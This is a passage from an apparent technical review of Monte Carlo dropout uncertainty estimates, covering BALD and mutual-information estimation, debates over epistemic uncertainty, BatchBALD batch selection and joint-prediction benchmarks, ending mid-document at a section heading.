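If four passes give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the mutual information is 0.368 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and if all four give 0.5, it is zero. Ranking images by total entropy would treat these cases alike because the mean probability is 0.5 in both, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that such a ranking can direct labelling effort to inputs that are just noisy.

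The estimate is too low on average. The mean entropy of the single passes is unbiased, but entropy is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of a noisy average tends to be lower than the entropy of the true average. If half of all masks give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the true score is 0.368, and the estimates average as follows:

| Passes | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.184 |
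| 4 | 0.281 |
| 10 | 0.335 |
| 100 | 0.365 |

With two passes, the estimate is zero whenever both happen to agree, which is half the time.

When the passes differ only slightly, the estimate averages about $(T-1)/T$ of the true value. This factor is the same for every input, so it doesn't change their ranking. The underestimate is worse when disagreement is rare. If one mask in a hundred confidently predicts a different class from all the others, the true score is 0.056, but an estimate from ten passes is exactly zero about nine times out of ten and averages 0.032. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) similarly note that a deep ensemble of only five or ten networks will systematically miss low-probability predictions, which affects the epistemic estimate most. Extra passes take much less compute than extra networks, so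 users of MC dropout can at least reduce this error.

The $T$-pass estimate is the exact mutual information between the label and a random choice among the $T$ passes, so it can't exceed the entropy of that choice, which is $\log T$, or 2.30 for ten passes. It also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes. With two classes, this second limit is lower. But if a classifier has a thousand classes and each mask makes it certain of a class picked at random, the true score is 6.91, and the estimate from ten passes can be at most a third of that. Scores computed with different numbers of passes are therefore not comparable when disagreement is large.

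Precision may matter less than this suggests if the goal is only to choose labels. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, estimated BALD from dropout passes in this way, using ten passes in one of their experiments. They deliberately drew new masks for each input instead of reusing one set, because the added noise usually improved the results. (Scoring several inputs jointly is different, and there the masks have to stay the same.)

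### Regression and the missing closed form

In regression, $T$ passes give a mixture of $T$ normals, and the mutual information is

$$I\approx h\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathcal N(y;\hat y_t,1/\tau)\Big]-\frac12\log\frac{2\pi e}{\tau}.$$

The second term is the entropy of a single normal, which is the same for every pass. The first has no closed form, because the integral contains the logarithm of a sum. But the mixture's density is easy to evaluate at any $y$, so one can estimate the term by drawing many values of $y$ from the mixture and averaging $-\log$ of the density at each. For a single output, numerical integration over a fine grid also works.

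Replacing the mixture with a single normal of the same mean and variance gives a simple formula for the mutual information, $\tfrac12\log(1+\tau v)$, where $v$ is the variance across passes. The formula can overestimate the mutual information but never underestimate it, because a normal has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. Suppose the passes give $+1$ and $-1$ equally often and the noise variance is 0.01. The two normals are twenty standard deviations apart, so a measured label would identify with near certainty which kind of mask produced it, and the mutual information is about $\log 2=0.693$ nats. The single normal has a variance of 1.01, and the formula gives $\tfrac12\log 101=2.31$ nats. Most of that normal's probability lies between the two outputs, where neither kind of mask predicts.

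As the noise shrinks further, the single-normal score grows without limit, while the exact score stays at 0.693. But the exact score approaches $\log T$ for any $T$ different outputs, however close together they are. The five passes from the earlier example (2.0, 2.4, 1.6, 2.9 and 2.1) would score $\log 5=1.61$, and so would five passes that differ only in the sixth decimal place. With all masks instead of five, and a different output for each, the limit is the entropy of the masks. This is the same for every input, so it cannot be used to rank inputs.

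A network that outputs only point predictions has no noise term. Each pass is then a point mass with a differential entropy of minus infinity, and a finite mixture of them has the same entropy, so the difference between the two is undefined. The user has to supply a noise level, and the score depends on the level chosen. For the five passes with $\tau=4$, the single-normal formula gives 0.28. The alternative split from that example, which halves the variance across passes and increases the noise to keep the total variance the same, gives 0.12.

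A poor approximation $q$ also makes the mutual information wrong, even if the entropies are computed exactly. In the earlier regression with one weight, a true slope of 2, noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a dropout rate of 0.1, each pass at $x=1$ predicts either 2 or 0. The exact mutual information under $q$ is 0.29, whether the network was trained on ten observations or ten thousand. Under the exact posterior, it falls from 0.05 with ten observations to 0.00005 with ten thousand.

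### Variance, nearest neighbours and pairwise distances

The simplest substitute is the variance across passes. If a network predicts its own noise variance for each input, the total predictive variance is the average of those noise variances plus the variance of the predicted means, and Gillis and Trappenberg treat the two parts as aleatoric and epistemic. The variance can be computed without a density, but it ignores the shape of the distribution. An output that jumps by 10 in one pass out of a hundred has about the same variance as one that is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. When the noise is small, the mutual information is 0.056 for the first output and 0.693 for the second.

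Variance and mutual information can also rank inputs differently for labelling when the noise differs between inputs. Suppose input A has a variance across passes of 0.04 and a noise variance of 0.01, while B has 1 and 4. B has the higher variance across passes, but A has the higher single-normal score, 0.80 compared with 0.11. If the uncertainty is normal, one label at A would cut its epistemic variance from 0.04 to 0.008, and one label at B would cut it from 1 to 0.8. B's reduction is larger in absolute terms, but A's is larger relative to the noise.

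Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer a principled way to choose. They define uncertainty as the loss someone expects from acting optimally on their current beliefs. This definition gives the variance if the loss is the squared error of a point prediction, and the entropy if it is the negative log-probability of the outcome. Someone who wants to minimize squared error therefore has good reason to label B, while someone who needs accurate probabilities should label A.

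Nearest-neighbour methods estimate entropy from output samples alone. Samples lie close together where the density is high, so the estimate averages the logarithm of each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour and adds a constant that depends on the number of samples. In 2018, Depeweg and colleagues formalised the split of predictive entropy into expected entropy and mutual information, and used such estimates for Bayesian networks that receive random noise as an extra input. These networks have no explicit output density even for a single weight setting, so both entropies have to be estimated from samples. The errors can be larger than the mutual information itself. If the true mutual information is 0.02 and each entropy is off by 0.05, the estimate may well be negative.

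A nearest-neighbour entropy estimate is unnecessary for MC dropout with a known noise level, because each pass has an explicit density. The estimate can fail completely when applied to the raw outputs without noise, because two passes with identical outputs have a distance of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

Pairwise-distance methods bound the mixture's entropy with a formula. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Berry and Meger with estimators of this kind for regression ensembles, published in 2023 and connected to BALD. For mutual information, one such expression is

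$$-\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T\log\Big(\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^T e^{-D_{ij}}\Big),$$

where $D_{ij}$ is a distance between the densities of passes $i$ and $j$. With the KL divergence, here $\tfrac\tau2(\hat y_i-\hat y_j)^2$, the result is never below the mixture's exact score, which follows from Jensen's inequality. With the Bhattacharyya distance, a measure of overlap that is a quarter as large for normals of equal variance, it is never above it. For outputs of $+1$ and $-1$ the different methods give:

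| Noise variance | Exact | Pairwise lower bound | Pairwise upper bound | Single normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.31 |
| 0.0001 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 4.61 |

The single normal works well when the passes overlap heavily, and the pairwise bounds work well otherwise. Two widely separated outputs are an unusually hard case for the single normal. In a wide layer, where each unit contributes little, the outputs may be spread smoothly enough for it to work. The bounds take more computation, since a hundred passes involve 10,000 distances, but for a single output this is still little computation compared with the passes. Both bounds are for the mixture of the $T$ passes, so the $\log T$ ceiling still applies.

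### Comparing whole densities

One can also measure directly how much the passes' densities differ, instead of subtracting entropies. Werner and Schmidt-Thieme (2025) tested this for choosing which points to label in regression, in *Bayesian Active Learning by Distribution Disagreement*. They applied dropout to a network that predicts a mean and a variance, and to a normalising flow, which transforms a normal distribution into a more flexible one through a series of invertible functions.

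The first of the three main proposed scores evaluates each pass's density on a grid of 200 points and sums the KL divergences from the passes to their average. The second, KL Pairs, compares each pass with the next instead of with the average. The third also compares consecutive passes, but uses the Wasserstein distance between samples. The baselines were BALD with differential entropy, several scores that use only one pass, and Coreset, which ignores uncertainty and picks inputs far from those already labelled.

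The experiments used four datasets with 3,760 to 34,522 training examples. Each run started with 200 labels and had a budget of 800 or 1,200. In the main comparison, each run acquired one label at a time. Werner and Schmidt-Thieme repeated every experiment 30 times and ranked the methods by how well the network predicted held-out data over the whole run.

KL Pairs had the best average rank by log-likelihood, followed by the grid version, BALD and Coreset. The entropy, standard deviation and peak density of a single pass did badly. This fits the theory, because a single pass mostly reflects the network's estimate of the noise in the data, and more labels don't reduce that noise. But the ranking depended on the measure and the model. Coreset narrowly beat KL Pairs by mean absolute error, and it also had a slight lead on the networks that predict a mean and a variance. When the methods picked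 50 or 200 labels at a time, the uncertainty scores gradually lost their advantage over random selection.

The evidence for the new scores over BALD is weaker than the ranking suggests. The appendix argues that the grid score differs from BALD, and for one pass the two terms do differ. Their sums are equal, however. Write $p_t$ for the density of pass $t$ and $\bar p$ for the average. The densities $p_t$ add up to $T\bar p$, so

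$$\sum_t\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\bar p)=-\sum_t h[p_t]-T\!\int\bar p\log\bar p\,dy=\sum_t\big(h[\bar p]-h[p_t]\big),$$

which is BALD. The gap in rank between them must come from numerical details, settings or chance. There is also a problem with one of the comparison methods, a version of BALD that uses standard deviations. As printed, it adds up signed differences between consecutive passes, so everything cancels except the first pass minus the last.

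KL Pairs is the average KL divergence over pairs of passes. Gillis and Trappenberg note that it equals the mutual information plus a reverse term, which is the average divergence from the mixture to each pass. For passes of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 this is $0.37+0.51=0.88$. The reverse term makes the score more sensitive to disagreement, but the term has no upper limit, and a single pass that gives a class almost zero probability can dominate the score. In regression with the same noise variance everywhere, the expected score is the variance across passes divided by the noise variance. For outputs of $\pm1$ and a noise variance of 0.01 it is 100, so comparing densities directly doesn't remove the sensitivity to small noise.

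The dropout rate also caused practical difficulties. The best rates on validation data ranged from about 0.008 to 0.05, far below the 0.5 common in earlier work on BALD. Werner and Schmidt-Thieme computed the dropout-based scores at a rate of 0.05. They also tried training at the best rate and switching to 0.05 only for scoring, which helped one score slightly and hurt two others. They suspect that the networks predicted worse with more dropout than they were trained with.

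### Does mutual information measure epistemic uncertainty?

The discussion so far assumes that mutual information is the right measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification (2021)* gives the usual argument, which is that fixing one hypothesis removes the epistemic uncertainty, so the entropy that remains is aleatoric. Since the right hypothesis is unknown, one averages that entropy over the posterior. On this argument, the rest of the total entropy, which is the mutual information, must be epistemic.

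Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject the interpretation of mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. They argue that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should, among other properties, be highest when the learner knows nothing. For two classes, they represent complete ignorance by a uniform distribution over the probability $\theta$ of the positive class. The total entropy is then 0.693 and the expected entropy is 0.5, so the mutual information is only 0.193. If the learner is instead sure that $\theta$ is either 0 or 1, with equal odds, the mutual information rises to its maximum of 0.693, even though the learner has ruled out every value in between.

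Wimmer and colleagues also propose that shifting the whole distribution without changing its spread should leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. Mutual information lacks this property. It is 0.005 nats for two passes of 0.45 and 0.55, but 0.014 nats for passes of 0.05 and 0.15, which are just as far apart. They object to the aleatoric term as well. A learner who knows nothing about $\theta$ can only say that the true noise lies between zero and the maximum, so an average entropy of 0.5 nats suggests knowledge the learner doesn't have.

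Bickford Smith and colleagues answer much of the first objection, although they also criticize the usual interpretation. They prove that, if enough data would eventually settle the parameters, mutual information is the learner's best estimate (under squared error) of how far the predictive entropy will fall in the long run. For example, if a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, many tosses will reveal it. The entropy won't fall at all if the coin is fair, and will fall by 0.693 if it always lands heads. The average fall over all possible coins is 0.193. If the coin is instead known to have either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, one toss will reduce the entropy by the full 0.693. On this reading, the order that Wimmer and colleagues find paradoxical is correct, because mutual information measures how much uncertainty the learner expects to lose,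 which need not be greatest for the learner who knows least.

A similar explanation applies when the passes are shifted from 0.45 and 0.55 to 0.05 and 0.15. Going from 0.05 to 0.15 triples the probability of an event, and those two hypotheses are easier to distinguish using labels than 0.45 and 0.55. Whether spread in the probabilities or expected learning should be called "epistemic uncertainty" depends partly on what the user wants to do with it.

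The coin also shows the weakness of this defence, because the estimate of 0.193, though right on average, is wrong for almost every particular coin. Bickford Smith and colleagues measured such errors in simple models with exact inference, after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. With little data, mutual information was a poor guide to the actual long-run fall in entropy, because the model's predictions of future data were still inaccurate. They add that in some earlier experiments, including one by Wimmer and colleagues, it would have been more accurate to assume that all of the predictive entropy would disappear.

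That argument alone would imply that choosing labels by total entropy works better than BALD, but in Bickford Smith and colleagues' experiments it worked worse. They suggest that BALD succeeds because it also estimates how much information the next label will give about the parameters. In the same simple models, BALD tracked this quantity more closely, and active learning usually looks only one or a few steps ahead. They don't claim that the result is general, and where prediction is the goal, they recommend scores that target predictions instead of parameters. Their explanation also assumes a Bayesian update, which MC dropout doesn't perform when it retrains. Linander and colleagues take a similarly practical view and call entropy-based measures flawed but useful.

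Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that mutual information does not always measure the uncertainty that more training data can remove. In the proof, a hidden bit determines the labels at one input but has no effect at a second, where all the training data come from. The training labels are fair coin flips, independent of the bit, so the mutual information at the first input stays at $\log 2$ however large the training set becomes. A single label from the first input would reduce it to zero. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as mutual information, some of it therefore never shrinks with more training data.

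One defense of the usual view is that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more data of the same kind. Young replies that this abandons the textbook definition, and that in practice people do rely on more data of the same kind, for instance when they validate a method by checking that its epistemic uncertainty falls as the dataset grows. Bickford Smith and colleagues had already included the choice of data in their definition of reducible uncertainty, so the two works largely agree that one should specify which data one means.

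Young's example still matters when training examples from the neglected region are rare rather than absent. If labels there are wrong 10% of the time, the two hypotheses predict 0.9 and 0.1, and the mutual information is 0.368. Ten labels from the region reduce it to below 0.007. But if only one training example in a thousand comes from the region, at least a quarter of the mutual information remains after 780 training examples. Young also constructs a Gaussian process in which each additional example from the well-covered region slightly increases the mutual information at the neglected input.

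These results concern the exact mutual information, but the disagreement that users compute can behave differently. Young proves that for ensembles, this disagreement can vanish while the exact value stays positive, or can consist of leftover noise from the random starting weights, at a scale set by the training settings. The dropout rate and layer width similarly affect the spread across dropout masks.

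## Predictions for several inputs at once

Some decisions depend on several labels together. A team that sends a specialist ten images at a time wants ten labels that are informative as a set, and ten near-copies of the highest-scoring image would be a poor choice. To judge a set, the team needs the joint predictive distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of labels. With MC dropout it is

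$$q(y_1,\dots,y_b\mid x_1,\dots,x_b)=\sum_z q(z)\prod_{i=1}^b p(y_i\mid x_i,z).$$

Given a single mask $z$, the labels are independent, so their probabilities multiply. Averaging over masks makes the labels dependent, because learning one label changes the probabilities of the masks and therefore the predictions for the other inputs. Marginal predictions, which treat each input separately, omit this dependence.

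*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows with an example about films that the omission can matter even without any further learning. A service recommends two of four films to a user who is equally likely to be one of two types. One type almost certainly enjoys film 1 and dislikes film 2, and the other type has the opposite taste. Film 3 has a 0.73 probability of pleasing one type and 0.5 of pleasing the other, and film 4 has the reverse. The marginal probability that the user likes a film is therefore 0.5 for films 1 and 2 and 0.62 for films 3 and 4. A service that uses only these marginals recommends films 3 and 4, which leaves a 13% chance that the user likes neither. Recommending films 1 and 2 would almost guarantee that the user likes one of them.

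### One mask for every input

Estimating the joint distribution requires running all the inputs through the network with the same dropout mask, then repeating this with new masks. Ordinary dropout draws a separate mask for each input, even within a batch. This makes the outputs independent, so the joint estimate is the product of the marginal predictions, whatever the network has learned.

Take two copies of one input, and suppose that half of all masks give class A a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The probabilities of the four label pairs are as follows:

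| Labels | Same mask for both copies | New mask for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| A, B | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| B, A | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| B, B | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Each copy has a BALD score of 0.368 nats, so the two scores sum to 0.736. The joint score is the entropy of the label pair minus its average entropy when the mask is known. With a shared mask, this is $1.164-0.650=0.514$. With a separate mask for each copy, it is $1.386-0.650=0.736$, as if the second label were as informative as the first.

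With a shared mask, the second copy adds 0.146 nats and the third adds 0.083. The total stays below $\log 2=0.693$ for any number of copies, because all that can be learned from the labels is which of the two kinds of mask is right. Summing the separate scores of ten copies instead gives 3.68 nats.

### BatchBALD

Batch methods based on BALD used to take the inputs with the highest separate scores. Kirsch and colleagues proposed BatchBALD, which scores the batch jointly:

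$$I(y_1,\dots,y_b;w)=H(y_1,\dots,y_b)-\sum_{i=1}^b\mathbb E_q\,H(y_i\mid x_i,w).$$

The second term is easy, because the labels are independent once the weights are fixed. The first term is a sum over all $c^b$ combinations of labels, where $c$ is the number of classes. With $T$ masks it is approximately

$$-\sum_{y_1,\dots,y_b}\bar q\,\log\bar q,\qquad \bar q=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\prod_{i=1}^b p(y_i\mid x_i,z_t).$$

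For ten images and ten classes, the sum has ten billion terms. The number of possible batches is an even bigger obstacle, since a pool of 1,000 images contains about $2.6\times10^{23}$ batches of ten.

Kirsch and colleagues deal with the second problem by building the batch greedily. They start with the input that has the highest individual score. At each later step, they score every remaining input together with those already chosen and add the best one, until the batch is full. For the pool of 1,000, this takes about 10,000 evaluations. The program stores the product of the probabilities for the inputs already chosen, so each evaluation only multiplies in one more factor.

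They compute the sum over label combinations with whichever of two methods is faster. In practice, they enumerate all combinations for about the first four inputs and use 10,000 random samples after that. With ten classes, four inputs have 10,000 combinations. When they sample, they sample only the labels of the inputs already in the batch and still sum exactly over the new candidate's classes.

The batch score is submodular, meaning that adding an input to a batch never raises the score more than adding it to a smaller part of that batch, as with the copies above. A known theorem therefore guarantees that the greedy batch reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score. This guarantee applies to the exact score under dropout's $q$ and doesn't cover sampling error. A high score under a poor $q$ also may not lead to an accurate network.

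The number of masks also matters more for a batch than for a single input, because the ceiling of $\log T$ (2.30 nats for ten masks) applies to the whole batch. Once the labels of the first few inputs would distinguish the ten masks, further candidates add nothing, and the choice between them is arbitrary. Kirsch and colleagues used ten masks for batches of ten in one experiment and batches of five in another.

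### How well the batches worked

On the MNIST digits, Kirsch and colleagues started with 20 labelled images, added ten at a time and retrained the network from scratch after each batch. They used 100 masks and repeated the experiment six times. The table gives the median number of labels needed to reach each accuracy, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets:

| Method | 90% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
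|---|---|---|
| BatchBALD | 90 (70–110) | 200 (190–230) |
| BALD, highest separate scores | 120 (120–170) | 250 (250 to over 300) |

BatchBALD with batches of ten performed nearly as well as choosing one image at a time, and took far less total time because the network needed less retraining. With batches of 40, BALD's accuracy dropped substantially and BatchBALD's only slightly. The joint score saved a moderate number of labels, 30 and 50 compared with BALD. BALD itself needed 25 and 85 fewer labels than in an earlier experiment, which had required 145 and 335. Kirsch and colleagues attribute that improvement to changes in the network and its training.

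The advantage was larger when the data contained duplicates. For the repeated-MNIST test, Kirsch and colleagues put three versions of every training image in the pool and added a little random noise to each. BALD then did worse than picking images at random, while BatchBALD performed as well as before. They also varied the number of extra copies:

| Extra copies of each image | BALD, labels to reach 90% | BatchBALD, labels to reach 90% |
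|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 |
| 1 | 160 | 100 |
| 2 | 280 | 100 |
| 4 | 300 | 100 |

On EMNIST, which has 47 classes of letters and digits, BALD was no better than random selection even without added duplicates, and BatchBALD beat both. On CINIC-10, a larger set of colour photographs, BatchBALD needed 1,170 labels to reach 59% accuracy, while BALD needed 1,330.

These results show that the joint score avoids redundant batches, but a much cruder method does too. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, compared BatchBALD with methods that pick inputs at random, with probabilities proportional to a power of each input's score. On MNIST, the random methods, including one that used only the separate BALD scores, did better than BatchBALD, both with dropout and with ensembles of five networks. If random noise is enough to make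 a batch diverse, BatchBALD's success is weak evidence that dropout's joint distribution is accurate.

Rubashevskii and colleagues mainly wanted a faster approximation for large batches. They show that the sum of the separate scores exceeds the joint score by exactly the total correlation, a measure of how much the labels reveal about one another. In the example with two copies, the total correlation is $0.736-0.514=0.222$. Their approximation subtracts only the mutual information between pairs of labels. This is exact for two inputs but can be very inaccurate for many similar ones. For ten copies it gives $3.68-45\times0.222=-6.3$, when the true joint score is about 0.69. The error at least pushes the selection away from duplicates, and on MNIST the approximation came fairly close to BatchBALD.

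More recent applications add practical constraints. In *ConBatch-BAL*, Morato, Andriotis and Khademi (2025) used MC dropout on aerial photographs to decide which buildings in Rotterdam an auditor should inspect, with a limit on travel distance per batch. Both of their strategies needed fewer rounds than random selection. They warn that the greedy guarantee may fail when some inputs use more of the budget than others. For example, one informative but distant building could use up the whole budget.

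### Choosing the same input twice

Joint scoring doesn't always prevent duplicates. In *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2025) constructed a classification problem with one input feature where the best batch of two under BatchBALD contains the same point twice. They argue that the score confuses epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. The labels near that point are noisy, so a second label there still looks informative.

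In the example with two copies, the second copy adds 0.146 nats. An unrelated input for which half the masks give 0.7 and half give 0.3 would add only 0.082, so BatchBALD prefers the copy. That can be the right choice if a second specialist judges the image independently. But most image datasets have one fixed label per image, and asking for it again adds nothing. The softmax model assumes that each copy's label has independent noise, so it overrates duplicates in such datasets.

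Ober and colleagues propose scoring the predicted probabilities instead of the labels. They treat the probabilities for a batch as jointly normal and compute the entropy of that distribution, which depends on the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix. If a batch contains two exact copies of an input, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the batch is ruled out. On CIFAR-10, their method was slightly more accurate than BatchBALD even when choosing one image at a time, and faster and more accurate with larger batches.

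However, they tested a different variational posterior. With dropout, the score would depend heavily on the normal approximation, because the exact differential entropy of the probabilities is minus infinity for every batch when the number of masks is finite. The normal approximation gives a finite value only if the batch has fewer inputs than sampled masks. For larger batches, Ober and colleagues adjust the covariance matrix with a standard shrinkage method.

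### Unbalanced batches and ensembles of dropout networks

Another way to fix poor batches is to improve the approximate posterior. Pop and Fulop (2018), in *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning*, found that MC dropout picked some MNIST digits much more often than others, especially in the first rounds. To check whether these digits were harder, they trained a network on all 60,000 training images and found that its predictions for them were not especially uncertain. Picking these digits more often also didn't make the final network better at classifying them.

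Pop and Fulop blame mode collapse, in which dropout's $q$ covers only one or a few peaks of the posterior. They therefore trained three dropout networks from different random starts and averaged predictions over the networks and their dropout masks. For the same number of labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this ensemble was the most accurate, followed by an ensemble of three networks without dropout at prediction time, and a single dropout network was the least accurate. The Brier score, a squared error for predicted probabilities (lower is better), was 0.0244 for the ensemble with dropout and 0.0297 for the ensemble without it.

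The improvement fits Pop and Fulop's explanation but doesn't establish it. They scored each image separately and added ten at a time, which also favours groups of similar images. When Kirsch and colleagues kept the single dropout network on EMNIST and changed only the scoring, the batches covered the classes much more evenly. At least part of the imbalance may therefore come from ignoring the joint distribution rather than from missing peaks in $q$.

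### Updating without retraining

A joint distribution also makes it possible to learn from new labels without training the network again. By Bayes' rule, the prediction for $x$ after new labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$ is

$$q(y\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_n)=\frac{q(y,y_1,\dots,y_n)}{q(y_1,\dots,y_n)},$$

where all the terms on the right also depend on the inputs. With a fixed set of $T$ masks, this amounts to a weighted average of their predictions. The weight of each mask is the probability it gave to the labels that arrived:

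$$q(y\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_n)\approx\sum_{t=1}^T v_t\,p(y\mid x,z_t),\qquad v_t\propto\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid x_i,z_t).$$

If the first copy in the earlier example turns out to be A, the two kinds of mask get weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The probability of A for the second copy rises from 0.5 to $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. With a new mask for each input, the probability would stay at 0.5.

However, the weights soon concentrate on a few masks, because each new label multiplies them by another factor. The effective number of masks is usually measured by $1/\sum_t v_t^2$. If the logarithms of the products are roughly normal with variance $s^2$ across masks, this number is about $Te^{-s^2}$. Labeling an input on which half the masks give 0.9 and half give 0.1 adds 1.2 to the variance. Even if each label adds only 1, independently of the others, the effective number falls from 10,000 to 67 after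 five labels and to about one after nine. It falls fastest with the labels that BALD scores as most informative, because the masks disagree most on them.

Using more masks delays the problem only a little, because each additional label in this example requires 2.7 times as many masks. Reweighting is also limited to thinned versions of the network already trained. If none of them fits the new labels well, the weight goes to whichever fits least badly. Retraining, however, can change the learned parameters.

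Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning*, tested this on MNIST. They first put together a sequence of informative training images, choosing them with the help of their known labels, so that 70 images were enough for 90% accuracy. After every image from the twentieth on, they trained a dropout network and gave it the next five labels in two ways, by reweighting its masks and by full retraining. They did the same with a random sequence. For each of five trained networks they repeated the reweighting five times, each time with 10,000 masks drawn from a set of 20,000. The table shows the average change compared with ignoring the five labels:

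| Sequence | Method | Change in cross-entropy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Reweighting masks | +0.16 | −5.7% |
| Informative | Retraining | −0.062 | +2.0% |
| Random | Reweighting masks | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| Random | Retraining | −0.075 | +1.8% |

Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the correct label, so lower is better. Retraining helped on both sequences, so the five labels contained useful information. Reweighting didn't help with the random labels, and it made predictions worse with the informative ones. This is probably because an average over many masks predicts better than a few masks that happened to fit five labels.

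Kirsch, Kossen and Gal suspect that simple sampling fails because the weight space has so many dimensions. They didn't vary the number of masks, so it is unclear whether they used too few or whether none fitted. They call it an initial experiment, and it covers only one dataset and one kind of network. The result is still directly relevant to BALD, whose score assumes this kind of update. Since the update made predictions worse on informative inputs, BALD's success in choosing labels must depend on retraining.

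### Benchmarks for joint predictions

Comparing joint predictions also avoids the infinite KL divergence from the exact posterior to dropout's $q$. Wen and colleagues note the same problem for ensembles and recommend comparing joint predictions for a finite number of inputs, where the divergence is finite. They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the expected divergence from the exact joint prediction is $d$, acting on the approximation loses at most $\sqrt{2d}$ in expected reward. This limit is 0.2 for $d=0.02$, but it reaches 1 at $d=0.5$ and is uninformative from there upwards.

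Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, turned this idea into a benchmark. A random neural network with two input features generates labels for a two-class problem, and each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 examples. The error is the average KL divergence from the generating network's probabilities to the method's prediction, for one test input or for ten together. Osband and colleagues tuned every method's settings, including the dropout rate, and used 1,000 sampled models to estimate each joint probability. The last column below divides the joint error by the single error:

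| Method | Error, one input | Error, ten inputs jointly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 | 10.6 |
| MC dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 | 10.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 | 10.6 |
| Independent normals for the weights | 0.129 | 1.375 | 10.7 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 | 8.5 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 | 7.9 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | 0.122 | 0.947 | 7.8 |

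A hypermodel is a network that generates another network's weights from random noise. Prior functions are fixed random networks, one for each ensemble member, whose outputs are added to those of the trained networks. They keep the members' predictions different where there is little data.

All the methods predict single inputs about equally well. When they predict the labels of ten inputs jointly, MC dropout's error is only 1.5% lower than a single network's, while MCMC's is 31% lower. A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its joint error should be about ten times its error on one input. The ratio is almost the same for MC dropout, so sharing masks between inputs barely reduced its joint error here, even though the masks do link its predictions.

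The plain deep ensemble did no better, so the weakness isn't specific to dropout. The tests favour methods that suit the random networks generating the data, and some of the training sets are so small that the prior strongly affects the results. But Osband and colleagues found similar results for joint predictions when they changed the generating network's width or nonlinearity. They then used the methods for Thompson sampling in a problem with 1,000 possible actions. Total losses over 50,000 steps correlated strongly with the joint errors but not significantly with the single-input errors.

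This benchmark works because it has only two input features, so ten random inputs are often close enough together that one's label helps predict another's. In high dimensions, random inputs are usually unrelated, and the joint error is little more than the sum of the single errors. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with logistic regression. With five or more features, a predictor that always predicts 50/50 had less than twice the error of an optimal predictor, even with 10,000 test inputs.

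Their solution is to pick two random inputs and draw all ten test inputs from those two, with repeats. A predictor then has to capture that labels for the same input are related and that labels for different inputs may not be. Repeating a single input wouldn't be enough, because a predictor that ignores its inputs and treats all labels as tosses of one unknown coin could get a perfect score. With two distinct inputs, a test set of ten was enough to separate the predictors in the logistic regression. On real datasets, the tuned methods again had similar marginal predictions but significantly different joint ones.

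Kirsch, Kossen and Gal object that this measures little more than the ability to update on two fixed inputs. They prefer tests based on active learning, with duplicates in the pool or informative sequences like the one in their experiment. The two approaches complement each other, since repeated pairs allow a controlled comparison between methods, while informative sequences are closer to real use.

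Later work on the testbed has mostly concerned alternatives to dropout. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the epinet, a small network attached to an ordinary one that takes a random index as an extra input. Changing the index changes the prediction, and holding it fixed across inputs gives a joint prediction, much as a fixed mask does. In the paper's comparison, which included dropout, all methods again had similar marginal predictions, but the epinet had better joint ones with less computation. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) repeated the evaluation with ten random seeds and reports that the epinet matched large ensembles with orders of magnitude less computation. The same group developed the epinet and the testbed, so independent tests on other problems would make the comparison more convincing.

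## How well the estimates track what the network does not know

An estimate of a network's epistemic uncertainty should be larger where there is no training data than close to the data, because the network has less information there. A simple test is to compare the estimates in a gap between two clusters of training points with those at the clusters. If a network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and applies dropout only to those units, the estimate in the gap can't exceed the larger of the estimates at the two clusters. This follows from a short formula for the variance across passes.

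### A gap between two clusters

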